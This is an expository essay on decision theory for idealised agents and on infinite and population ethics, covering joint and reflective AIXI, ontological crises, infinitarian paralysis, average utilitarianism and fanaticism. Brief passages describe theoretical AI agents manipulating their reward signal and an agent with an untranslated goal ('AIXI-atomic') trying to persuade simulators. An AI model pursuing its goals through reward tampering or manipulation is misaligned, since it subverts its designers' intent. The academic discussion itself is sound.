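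### The joint version

Some of the dispute is about a different agent, one that must predict its own actions as well as its percepts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study such an agent, which they call *joint AIXI*. It applies Solomonoff induction to its whole history of actions and percepts, treated as a single sequence. People had usually assumed that this agent would fail, but had not proved it.

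Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule. However long the rule has held, the probability it gives to the correct next reward will again fall short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem because one of its programs copies the action to the reward and is never wrong. The probability AIXI gives to the whole sequence of rewards therefore can't fall below that program's initial weight.

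A small change to joint AIXI removes the failure. The probabilities that Solomonoff induction gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret this gap as death. If the agent rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, it learns any deterministic, computable environment that never stops producing percepts. The probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1 whatever actions it takes. Whether something similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem.

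The negative result covers the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce the sequence that confuses it. The theorems are also about prediction, so they don't establish whether joint AIXI would despair or destroy itself. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether it would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

Joint AIXI also wouldn't reason about Model 2 as Christiano describes. Under joint AIXI, a purely physical model of the universe predicts the agent's action too. If the agent considers an action that the model rules out, the model loses all its weight in that calculation, and the agent relies on other models to predict what follows. The agent therefore treats its actions as evidence about which world it is in, as an evidential decision theorist would. This means a physical model can affect the agent's choice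 even though the agent's action causes nothing in that model.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer another variant, *reflective AIXI*, which can consider environments containing agents as powerful as itself. It does this with a *reflective oracle*, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. They say this resolves the problems they found in joint AIXI, although reflective AIXI still needs unlimited computing power.

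In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions and consider whole universes that contain them. They prove that these agents give some probability to the true universe from the start, so the agents' predictions converge to the truth. Such agents can at least represent their choices as coming from a physical process.

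Meulemans and colleagues' agents can also care about worlds that a causal decision theorist would ignore. Suppose an agent and an exact copy must each decide whether to cooperate, without communicating. The agent can't cause its copy to do anything, but its decision is excellent evidence of what the copy will decide. These agents take that evidence into account, so they would cooperate if mutual cooperation were better for both than mutual refusal. If one of them cared *only* about what its copy did, it would still prefer some acts to others, whereas causal decision theory would rank them all equally.

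### When the things an agent values do not exist

An agent can also lose its influence in an ontological crisis. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes a machine that learned classical physics and has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its goal defines by the movement of atoms. If the machine switches to a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects, it may no longer be able to tell which states of the room meet its goal.

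Defining the goal in terms of percepts, as AIXI does, avoids the problem because the agent's sensors stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the room. A reward signal is only a stand-in for the room, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the utility function instead. For each state s in the new theory, the agent works out which states in the old theory it might correspond to, and how strongly. If φ(o | s) is the probability that s corresponds to the old state o, the new utility function is

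U′(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U(o)

where the sum is over all the old states.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for translations in both directions that make the two theories agree as closely as possible. If the agent translates a state from the new theory into the old one, predicts an action's effect there and translates the result back, the answer should be close to the new theory's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and both theories should predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the total.

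De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc ran a simple search ten times from random starting points, and the best translation matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The new second square matched the old second, the new fourth matched the old third, and the new middle square was split almost evenly between those two old squares. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end. If it had valued the four old squares at 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle square would have been worth about 1.5.

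De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for theories that have a finite number of states and share the same actions and sensors, and it takes too much computation for large ones. It also looks for the best available match, which might still be poor, for example if an agent wanted to please a ghost and then learned that there were no ghosts.

### Acting on the chance that the old theory was right

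An agent that doesn't translate its goal could keep acting on the old theory. *Ontology identification*, an essay on LessWrong, describes AIXI-atomic, a version of AIXI whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its designers know about atoms but not about nuclei or quantum physics, so they define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four others, and treat carbon atoms as basic objects. They also let the agent consider only universes made of such atoms.

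When AIXI-atomic sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that the universe is quantum. The simplest explanation it can form is that an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its camera. AIXI-atomic therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. According to the essay, it is not obvious what the agent would do.

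AIXI-atomic gives quantum universes a probability of zero. *Ontology identification* points out that it would behave identically if it believed in quantum universes but gave all of them the same utility. This is the same equivalence as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem.

Suppose this second agent thinks it has a one-in-a-billion chance of being in a simulation run on a classical computer. It can make 1,000 tonnes of ordinary diamond, or it can send a message that, if it is in such a simulation, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of persuading whoever runs the simulation to make one tonne of "true" diamond. The agent places no value on ordinary diamond, and the message yields an expected 10^(−9) × 10^(−3) × 1 = 10^(−12) tonnes of true diamond, so the agent sends the message.

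An agent that had translated its goal would make the ordinary diamond. But the untranslated agent has no reason to adopt the translation, because by its present values it would give up a 10^(−12)-tonne gain and get nothing in return. A designer who wants the translated goal therefore has to arrange it in advance. De Blanc suggests giving the agent a range of possible theories and translating its utility function into all of them before turning it on.

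This still leaves some decisions about what the designers wanted. The obvious translation of "carbon atom" is a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, but someone has to decide whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we know which parts of a human mind it has and which it lacks. The agent could ask its programmers, but if it also defined programmers in terms of basic carbon atoms, it would first have to work out whether it had any programmers.

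## Can anyone change the value of an infinite or very large world?

Many people want the world to contain more happiness and less suffering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if the world is infinite, these values may be as hard to influence as those of someone who cares only about a library that burned down long ago.

Bostrom's paper *Infinite Ethics* (2011) is about theories that value a world by adding up the value of everything in it. Total utilitarianism, for example, adds up everyone's welfare. Cosmologists don't know whether the universe is infinite. In the simplest version of the standard Big Bang model, it is infinite unless space curves back on itself, and Bostrom says the data suggest that it doesn't. Such a universe would contain infinitely many planets, and presumably infinitely many happy and unhappy people.

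### Infinitarian paralysis

Mathematicians use the symbol ℵ₀ for the number of whole numbers, which is the smallest infinity. For any finite number n,

ℵ₀ + n = ℵ₀  ℵ₀ − n = ℵ₀  2 × ℵ₀ = ℵ₀

Imagine an endless queue of people numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If ten more people join at the front, everyone else moves back ten places, and the queue uses the same numbers as before. If ten people leave, the rest move up. Even a second endless queue can merge with the first, one taking the odd numbers and the other the even ones.

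Suppose that each happy person adds 1 to the good in the world, each unhappy person adds 1 to the bad, and there are infinitely many of both. If someone makes a million unhappy people happy, the good goes from ℵ₀ to ℵ₀ + 1,000,000, which is still ℵ₀, and the bad goes from ℵ₀ to ℵ₀ − 1,000,000, which is also ℵ₀. A dictator who makes a million happy people miserable leaves both totals unchanged too. A theory based only on these totals therefore implies that everything anyone could do is equally good.

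Bostrom calls this "infinitarian paralysis" and thinks that a theory that cannot avoid it should be rejected. (The name is a little misleading, since an agent that ranks all its acts equally may do anything.)

The dictator's difficulty differs slightly from the historian's. He changes a million lives, but the change doesn't show up in the theory's arithmetic. His influence is undefined rather than zero, because the difference between his best and worst acts would be infinity minus infinity. *On infinite ethics*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes a world with infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1. The total depends on the order in which we add the same people. If we keep repeating +2, −1, it grows forever. If we repeat +2, −1, −1, it cycles through 2, 1 and 0, and with three −1s after each +2 it falls forever.

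### Acting as if the world were finite

A natural reply is that the world might be finite. Suppose a doctor is 99% sure that the world is infinite, and can treat either 1,000 patients or 10. The two options are equally good if the world is infinite, but treating 1,000 is better by 990 patients if it is finite, so she should treat the 1,000. This is effective disbelief again, because she chooses as if she were certain that the world was finite.

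To get this answer, she has to set aside the worlds where her options tie and compare them in the remaining worlds, because the expected utility of each option would be infinite or undefined. She also has to assume that her choice doesn't affect whether the world contains infinite good or infinite bad. Armstrong and O'Rourke's theorem needed the same kind of assumption, which failed in the case of the radio operator who could break his own transmitter.

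The doctor probably violates it too. Suppose she could give her budget to a physicist who has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of creating a new universe with infinitely many happy people and no unhappy ones. Treating the patients is worth 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 more than treating the smaller group, but funding the physicist is worth 10⁻³⁰ × ∞, which is infinite. Any probability above zero gives the same result, and Carlsmith points out that a reasonable person can't assign exactly zero, because then no evidence could ever persuade them that infinite effects were possible.

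Bostrom calls this the problem of *fanaticism*. Once an agent admits infinite values, the smallest chance of an infinite good outweighs everything finite. Carlsmith imagines a choice between a blue button, which guarantees a utopia lasting trillions of years, and a red button, which has an inconceivably small chance of creating one that lasts forever. The fanatic presses red. She would press it even if the chance were trillions of times smaller, or if it also tortured a huge number of kittens. She would do so even if the prize were a single, slightly happy lizard floating in space for eternity. (Whether an agent should ever let such small chances decide is a broader dispute, which also arises for finite prizes.)

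The doctor could avoid fanaticism by ignoring every possibility that involves infinity, but this leads to what Bostrom calls *distortion*. Suppose a research council is 99.9% sure that the universe is infinite. One project would save a million people, but only if the universe is infinite. Another would save 1,000, but only if the universe is finite. The first project would save 999,000 people on average and the second would save one, but a council that ignores infinite worlds has to fund the second. It would keep making such decisions even as the evidence for an infinite universe grew.

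### Counting only what the agent adds

Perhaps the doctor should have asked how much good her act *adds*, rather than evaluating the whole world. In a world where infinitely many people have a welfare of 1, raising ten of them to 2 adds 10, which is clearly worth doing. Carlsmith summarises this reply as "Size of drop, not size of bucket", adapting a line from the philosopher William MacAskill. He finds it good enough that he wouldn't be very worried if paralysis were the only problem.

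Bostrom considers the same repair, under which an agent counts only the value it causes. It works as long as everything the agent might cause is finite. If there is any chance of causing something infinite, fanaticism returns. And if two acts might each cause an infinite amount of good, the agent must again compare infinities. Bostrom also worries that repairs of this sort gradually give up the ideas that made the original theory attractive, such as the total utilitarian's aim of making the world as good as possible, whoever or whatever makes it so.

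Even ordinary acts might have infinite effects. If the universe lasts forever, eating a sandwich today could change which short-lived minds form by chance in the distant future, although nobody could predict how. The issue is more pressing for evidential decision theorists. Carlsmith considers someone deciding whether to spend $5,000 on a donation that saves a life or on a family holiday. In an infinite universe, there may be infinitely many people almost exactly like her who face the same choice. If she donates, that is strong evidence that they do too, so under evidential decision theory her choice counts as saving infinitely many lives and giving up infinitely many holidays. Those are the same number in cardinal arithmetic, so her influence is too large to measure by counting lives and holidays.

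One commenter on Carlsmith's essay objects that infinities have little relevance to real decisions, because the physical theories that imply an infinite universe also imply that people can affect only a finite part of it. Carlsmith agrees that causal influence is probably finite, but replies that those theories might be wrong about its limits. He also says he takes evidential-style reasoning seriously enough to give infinite influence a substantial probability.

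### Changing how value is added up

Even if a finite change doesn't affect an infinite total under ordinary addition, it might under a different method. Bostrom examines the *hyperreal numbers*, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinite ones. Adding 1 to an infinite hyperreal number makes it larger, so each person rescued increases the total.

A world's hyperreal value comes from listing its people and keeping a running total of their welfare. If everyone has welfare 1, the totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on. If someone raises the first person's welfare to 2, the totals become 2, 3, 4 and so on. Every total is now higher by 1, so the world's value is higher by exactly 1.

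For some lists, the running total never settles. Carlsmith gives the example of people at 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1 and so on, where the total cycles through 1, −1 and 0 forever. To give this world a value, the method needs an *ultrafilter*, a rule that settles which infinite sets of positions count. It must choose exactly one of three sets, the positions where the total is 1, those where it is −1 or those where it is 0, and that total becomes the world's value. There is no ethical reason to prefer one choice over the others. Rearranging the list can also change the answer. And since multiplying an infinite hyperreal number by 10⁻³⁰ still gives an infinite one, the doctor would still fund the physicist.

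Another of Bostrom's proposals, the *extended decision rule*, ranks acts mainly by the chance of an infinite good minus the chance of an infinite bad. To see where determined utilitarians might end up, Carlsmith discusses a similar rule that sorts worlds into four types.

| Pleasure | Pain | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Finite | ∞ |
| Finite | Infinite | −∞ |
| Infinite | Infinite | 0, or not comparable with other mixed or finite worlds |
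| Finite | Finite | Pleasure minus pain |

Suppose that infinitely many people live in bliss forever, except that each once gets a speck of dust in one eye. Both pleasure and pain are infinite, so this world belongs in the third row. So does a world where infinitely many people suffer eternal torture but each enjoys one lollipop. Someone following the rule would therefore give up the first world for a gamble that almost certainly leads to the second but has a tiny chance of leading to the eternal lizard, which belongs in the top row. Carlsmith considers this worse than almost any conclusion philosophers have accepted. Anyone who is sure of being in a mixed world and of staying in one would also still be paralysed under the rule.

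### Position and fairness

Carlsmith's current favourite is "probably" *expansionism*, which compares two worlds by starting from a point in space and time and growing a region evenly in all directions. One world is better if the total value inside the region eventually stays higher in that world by more than some fixed amount, whatever the starting point. Helping a single person counts, because the comparison includes her gain once the region reaches her. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius extended this method to choices with uncertain outcomes by comparing the expected value at each location.

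According to expansionism, it matters where people are. Imagine an infinite line of planets 100 units apart, each a utopia worth 1, with no contact between them. If someone moves them to 99 units apart, a stretch of length L contains about L/99 utopias instead of L/100, an increase of L/9,900. That increase has no upper limit, so expansionism implies that the move would be worth making even if it also added a million hellish planets, each worth −1. The extra utopias outnumber the hellish planets once the stretch is longer than 9.9 billion units. Yet nobody on the original planets would notice the move, and the people on the new planets would suffer.

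A related approach gives some positions more weight than others so that the total stays finite. In a simple version, people live in numbered rooms with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the first four people have a welfare of +1 and everyone else has −1, the total is 15/16 − 1/16 = 7/8. Four happy people outweigh an infinite number of unhappy ones because of their room numbers. The total can still be infinite if welfare rises as fast as the weights fall.

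The principle that position shouldn't matter conflicts with another attractive principle, that a world is better if it is better for infinitely many people and worse for nobody. Carlsmith describes a world with one person for every whole number, positive or negative, whose welfare equals that number. If everyone gets one extra unit, everyone is better off, but the world still has exactly one person at each welfare level, so it is no better if position doesn't matter.

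| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| After | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Everyone is better off, but both worlds contain exactly one person at every level. If it doesn't matter who is at which level, the two worlds are equally good, and helping infinitely many people has achieved nothing. Carlsmith says philosophers give up this neutrality more often than they give up the principle about helping people, but he is unhappy with both options.

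He concludes that infinite ethics undermines the hope for a simple utilitarian theory that covers every case, and that rival theories have the same problem because they also need a way to choose between infinite worlds. He adds that nearly all this work concerns the smallest infinity, so larger ones may undermine any theory that works for the smallest. He advises helping civilisation reach a wiser future, where people may understand the question better. He would be nervous about anyone who abandoned useful work today because of an argument about infinity.

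### When duplicates add nothing

Someone could avoid infinite totals by counting each *kind* of experience only once. On this view, if two people have exactly the same headache, the world is no worse than if one of them had it. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom asks the underlying question of whether two brains in identical states produce two experiences or one. He argues for two, partly because the alternative would make much of what we do pointless in a very large world.

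A brain of limited size can probably have only finitely many distinguishable experiences, so the value of a world would then be finite too. But a large enough world already contains all of these experiences. Suppose a particular headache has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of occurring in any one region the size of the observable universe. If there are N other independent regions, the chance that the headache occurs in none of them is about e^(−N/10⁵⁰).

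| Other regions | Chance that the headache occurs in none of them |
|---|---|
| 10⁵⁰ | 37% |
| 10⁵¹ | 0.0045% |
| 10⁵² | About 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

A doctor who cures the headache improves the world only if it occurs nowhere else. In an infinite world of this kind, it almost certainly occurs somewhere else, so her influence is zero. (This zero is a real one, unlike infinity minus infinity.)

If she gives even a 1% chance to a world small enough for the headache to be unique, she will cure it, provided that she doesn't have to give up anything else she values. All the values are finite, so no infinite value can outweigh this reason. In a small world she would mostly behave like an ordinary benevolent person, because two people's experiences almost never match exactly. But she would be indifferent between curing one headache and curing a thousand exact copies of another, equally painful headache.

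The main objection to counting kinds of experience is that suffering seems to matter to each person who suffers, however many others feel the same. Carlsmith imagines a button that creates another infinity of suffering people every second. Someone who counts kinds of experience would see nothing wrong with pressing it if those kinds of suffering already existed. Carlsmith is somewhat inclined to say that the worlds with and without the extra people are the same, but he would still want to keep people away from the button.

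### Average welfare

Even a finite world can be hard for an average utilitarian to influence. Tarsney estimates how many beings with welfare have ever lived. Counting only mammals, and assuming that 10¹¹ were alive at any time over the past 66 million years and that each lived for a year, he gets 6.6 × 10¹⁸ lives. One extra unit of welfare then raises the average by at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. If all vertebrates count, he estimates at least 5 × 10²² lives, so the same unit raises the average by at most 2 × 10⁻²³.

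These tiny differences still rank the options, but the size of the population affects *which* option is best. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and his co-author Teruji Thomas divide everyone into those the choice affects, X, and a background population of N people with an average welfare of c. If X contains n people, the overall average is

c + (total welfare of X − c × n) / (n + N)

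When N is very large, n + N is nearly the same for every option, so the best option is the one with the largest total in the brackets. That total is the sum, over all the affected people, of how far each person's welfare exceeds c. Average utilitarianism therefore comes to agree with *critical-level utilitarianism*, an additive theory on which a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a fixed level, which here is the background average.

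Tarsney and Thomas consider 10 billion people, each at a welfare of 1. One option raises them all to 2, and another leaves them at 1 but creates new people at 1.5. With no background population, an average utilitarian always prefers the first option, because the second can never bring the average above 1.5. Now suppose that the second option creates a trillion people and that there is also a background population whose average welfare is 0.

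| Background population | Average if the 10 billion rise to 2 | Average if a trillion people are created at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | About 1.495 |
| 10⁹ | About 1.82 | About 1.494 |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.51 × 10⁻⁶ |

The ranking reverses once the background exceeds about 3.4 billion people. With a background of 10¹⁸ people, creating the new people raises the average about 150 times as much as the first option does, though both effects are tiny. If the background average were 1.6, the new lives would lower the overall average and the first option would rank higher.

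This matters for how much an average utilitarian should care about human extinction. The number of future people has a limited effect on the average if there is no background population, but if there is a large one, the importance of preventing extinction grows roughly in proportion to that number, as it does for a total utilitarian. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other theories, including some egalitarian ones.

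Their theorem covers only finite populations. In an infinite one, the obvious approach is to average the welfare of the first person, then the first two, then the first three, and see where the average settles. Helping any finite number of people doesn't change where it settles, so the average utilitarian's tiny influence becomes zero.

### The chance of being the only mind

Even in finite worlds, the agreement with an additive theory can fail when the agent is unsure how large the population is. Solipsism is the extreme case. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, Tarsney argues that no reasonable person should give solipsism a probability below about one in a billion.

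He reaches that figure by first arguing that, since philosophers disagree so much about the basic nature of reality, we should be at most 90% confident that the everyday picture is roughly right. Most of the remaining 10% should go to possibilities nobody has thought of, but at least a tenth of it, or 1% overall, should go to known alternatives. There don't seem to be thousands of known alternatives as plausible as solipsism, or any that are vastly more plausible, so solipsism's probability should be at most a few orders of magnitude below 1%. In an informal poll of 32 people on social media, the median answer among those who gave a single figure was 1%.

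Tarsney imagines an average utilitarian called Ava, who gives solipsism a probability of 10⁻⁹ and believes that, if it is false, 10¹⁸ beings have welfare. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand others a thousand units each.

| Option | Others exist (probability 1 − 10⁻⁹) | Only Ava exists (probability 10⁻⁹) | Expected change in average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a million units to others | 10⁻¹² | 0 | About 10⁻¹² |
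| Take one unit herself | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | About 10⁻⁹ |

Taking the unit is about a thousand times better in expectation, although Ava is almost certain that giving would do a million times as much good. The options would be about equally good if her probability for solipsism were 10⁻¹². At 10⁻⁹, she should give her own welfare about a billion times the weight of anyone else's.

Other small worlds have a similar effect. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the universe will only ever contain 10²⁰ beings with welfare, and a 99% chance that it will contain 10⁵⁰. The same benefit changes average welfare 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller population. After weighting by probability, the benefit still counts about 10²⁸ times as much there, so Tarsney says that an average utilitarian would base nearly all her decisions on the future she considers unlikely.

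Some related theories, such as *variable value* theories, reduce the problem. These multiply average welfare by a factor that rises with population size but eventually levels off. In one version, large populations get about a billion times the weight of a single person, enough that Ava should give the million units away. But if the population is 10²² and she can give others only a thousand units, she should be selfish again. A theory that gives rapidly decreasing weight to better-off people can make the problem much worse. In one of Tarsney's examples, giving a million people one unit each has an expected value below 10⁻⁴³³⁷, compared with about 10⁻⁹ for keeping one unit.

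*Saving average utilitarianism from Tarsney*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds with the *self-indication assumption*, the idea that because you exist, you should consider a world more likely in proportion to how many observers it contains. If all 10¹⁸ beings count as observers, Ava's probability for solipsism falls from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻²⁷. Taking the unit is then worth about 10⁻¹⁸, and giving the million units away is worth a million times as much. The extra probability of a large world almost exactly offsets how little she can change its average.

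The reply depends on who counts as an observer. If only beings with exactly Ava's experiences count, there might be just one of them whether or not anyone else exists, and her probabilities would stay the same. The assumption is also controversial because it strongly favours enormous populations. If Ava initially gave an infinite population any chance, she would end up assigning it all of her probability, and in that world nothing she did for a finite number of people would change the average.

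## Should a very unlikely world decide what to do because influence there is great?

The doctor funds the physicist because the prize is infinite, but a large enough finite prize can have the same effect. A world's weight in a decision depends on both its probability and the agent's influence there, so a world that is a billion times less probable than another can still count for more if the agent has more than a billion times as much influence in it.

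Suppose a donor is about to give $5,000 to a charity and is sure the money will save one life. An unarmed stranger stops her and asks for the money instead. He says he comes from outside our universe and will use his powers there to save 10²³ people. She doesn't believe him but can't rule out his story, so she gives it a probability of 10⁻²⁰.

| Possible world | Probability | Lives saved if she gives to the charity | Lives saved if she gives to the stranger |
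|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger is lying | Almost 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The stranger is telling the truth | 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | 10²³ |
| Expected lives saved | | 1 | 1,000 |

Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*. If the donor lowers her probability to 10⁻³⁰, the stranger can promise 10³³ lives. Adding ten zeros takes him a few seconds, and she would need a reason to become ten billion times more sceptical in the same time. (There may also be unlikely worlds where paying him costs just as many lives, which is a separate complication.)

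Few people think she should pay, but similar arithmetic appears in serious arguments about how to do good. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk mentions Bostrom's suggestion that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of one percent might matter a hundred times as much as saving a million people directly, because humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years.

### What fanaticism claims

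In the last section, fanaticism was about infinite prizes. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, uses a version that needs only finite ones:

For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that a gamble yielding V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

The 0 can stand for any starting point, not just an empty world. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value accepts fanaticism, since any V greater than v/ε is enough. Wilkinson wants to show that people who reject expected value theory should accept fanaticism too.

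One objection to fanaticism is that it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when it had a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These mistakes are a reason to put less trust in the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, but they don't show that it is wrong about a chance of 10⁻²⁰.

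### A chain of small trades

Nick Beckstead devised the simplest argument for fanaticism, and he and Teruji Thomas develop it in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Suppose you can save one life for certain, and someone offers to exchange this for a 0.999999 chance of saving ten billion lives, which looks like an excellent trade. The next offer multiplies the probability by 0.999999 and raises the number of lives to 10 to the power of ten billion. After about 46 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below 10⁻²⁰. If every trade is an improvement and "better than" is transitive (A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C), the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain.

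Someone who accepts transitivity can avoid fanaticism only by refusing one of the trades. At some point, they must say that no prize is great enough to make up for a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of success. Wilkinson admits that many people would find this easier to accept than fanaticism, so he asks what else they would then have to accept.

A critic might prefer saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of lives, but still give up an extra hour of life for one person in exchange for the same chance of a large enough prize. An 80-year life contains about 700,000 hours, so multiplying both outcomes by 700,000 turns the hour into a life and the prize into a larger prize. She now prefers the certain option, so her ranking has reversed even though both options grew by the same factor.

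Suppose instead that she prefers the hour, and would prefer even a second. Then as the probability rises in tiny steps from one in a billion to 1, her judgement must change sharply at some step. She might have to say that an astronomical number of lives at a probability of 0.0010000 is no better than one second of life at 0.0010001. The steps can be as small as we like, so she would need to know probabilities with unlimited precision. Wilkinson finds both answers more absurd than fanaticism.

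### Distant galaxies and ancient history

*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) sets out in detail another of Beckstead and Thomas's arguments against refusing the trades. Suppose an agent can create happy lives nearby by choosing X or Y, and that happy lives may also exist in a distant galaxy the agent cannot affect.

| | Event with probability 0.99 | Event with probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
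| X | 1,000,000 lives | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1,000 lives |
| Distant galaxy, whatever the agent does | 1,000 lives | 0 |
| X and the galaxy | 1,001,000 lives | 0 |
| Y and the galaxy | 1,000 lives | 1,000 lives |

X is clearly better than Y, since it gives a much higher chance of many more lives. But with the galaxy included, the choice is between a 99% chance of 1,001,000 lives and a certainty of 1,000. Someone who prefers the certainty must therefore choose Y because of a galaxy that is the same whichever they choose. We can build a similar case for any trade in the chain that a critic refuses.

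Wilkinson makes a similar complaint about some theories that reject fanaticism. Under these theories, which of two present-day options is better can depend on how much happiness there was in ancient Egypt, even though neither option affects it, so a donor might have to study Egyptology before choosing a charity.

Other theories avoid this when the agent knows what happened in Egypt, but not when she is unsure. Wilkinson shows this using *stochastic dominance*. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Hardly anyone denies that the dominant gamble is better.

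Suppose the donor can either save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving an enormous number, and has very little idea how good or bad life was in the ancient world. Saving one life raises total value, past and future together, to a given level only if the total would otherwise have fallen short by one life or less. The gamble has a one-in-a-billion chance of raising the total to that level whenever the shortfall is no larger than the prize. If her uncertainty about the past is spread widely enough and the prize is large enough, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching any given level. It then stochastically dominates saving the one life.

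A *Cauchy distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with unusually heavy tails, has the right shape if its scale is at least v/ε, which here is a billion lives. Wilkinson also cites Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is similar enough to favour many one-in-a-billion gambles. If that is right, people who reject fanaticism might still have to make choices that look fanatical.

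Wilkinson's final argument replaces Egypt with the Indus Valley civilisation, about which we know even less. Before doing any research, the donor must prefer the gamble, because it dominates. Yet she knows that years of excavation would eventually tell her how good life there was, and that she would then no longer prefer the gamble, whatever she had learned. (This assumes that a *known* past makes no difference to her ranking.) Wilkinson thinks it deeply irrational to keep a preference that any possible discovery would overturn.

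### Do the premises hold?

Russell replies that the general principles behind both arguments also cause problems for the fanatic. The argument from the distant galaxy relies on *separability*, the principle that a part of the world that is the same under both options never affects which option is better. Russell adapts a proof that separability contradicts stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

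Let W be a gamble that creates 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Two more gambles depend on w, the number of lives W produces, and on the toss of an extra coin.

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | w | w |
| X | 1 | 2w − 1 |
| Y | 2w − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2w | 2w |

X creates 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8 and so on, which is always one fewer than W at the same probability. W is therefore better than X, and for the same reason better than Y. Suppose X takes place here and Y in a distant galaxy. Separability implies that replacing X with W is an improvement, and so is replacing Y with another copy of W. But two copies of W produce 2w lives, the same number that X and Y produce together in every case, so the two replacements cannot have improved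 anything.

Russell keeps stochastic dominance, so he has to restrict separability or give up something else. He could apply separability only to gambles with a finite number of outcomes. This avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism, but the reason to believe in separability was that distant events seem irrelevant, which doesn't depend on how many outcomes a gamble has. He could also deny that enough extra good in one galaxy can always make up for a loss in another. A galaxy might come to contain so much value that further happy lives there add almost nothing. Separability could then be true without exceptions, but fanaticism would be false, given a few further assumptions.

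The Indus Valley argument depends on a principle Russell calls *negative reflection*: if X would be no better than Y whatever the agent learned, X is no better than Y now. Fanatics violate this principle themselves. If fanaticism is true, there are gambles like W whose prizes grow so fast that the gamble is better than any prize it could yield. If two independent gambles are of this sort and the second has slightly larger prizes, the second is better. But once the agent learns which prize the second gamble yields, that prize is worse than the first gamble, whose result is still unknown. The fanatic therefore also has a preference that every possible result would overturn.

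A fanatic could reject negative reflection, but would then lose the Indus Valley argument. Fanaticism also violates a closely related principle, and rejecting that one has the odd consequence that free information can make a plan worse. For example, "Take the offer if it turns out to be at least as good as refusing" could be a worse plan than refusing outright. Russell finds a weaker principle that the fanatic can keep, and proves that, together with several other assumptions, it implies fanaticism about gains, about losses or about both. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and considers every consistent view he has found very strange.

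### A rescue at sea

Kowalczyk defends fanaticism, but only for rescues. In one example, a volcano threatens two islands, and a captain can take his boat to only one of them. He is certain to reach the small island, where one person lives. Four people live on the large island, but the sea around it is only calm enough to cross a third of the time.

Suppose first that the captain doesn't know who is on which island, and that each of the five people is equally likely to be the one on the small island. If he goes to the small island, each of them has a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. If he tries for the large one, each has a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, or 4/15. Trying for the large island gives everyone a better chance, so Kowalczyk concludes that it is the better choice. Learning the names of the people on each island shouldn't change this, because it doesn't matter who is saved.

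If there are n people on the small island, m on the large one, and a probability p of reaching the large one, the chances are n/(n + m) for the small island and p × m/(n + m) for the large one. The large island is the better choice whenever p × m is greater than n. If p is 10⁻²⁰, the captain should abandon one person on the small island to try to reach any population above 10²⁰ on the large one.

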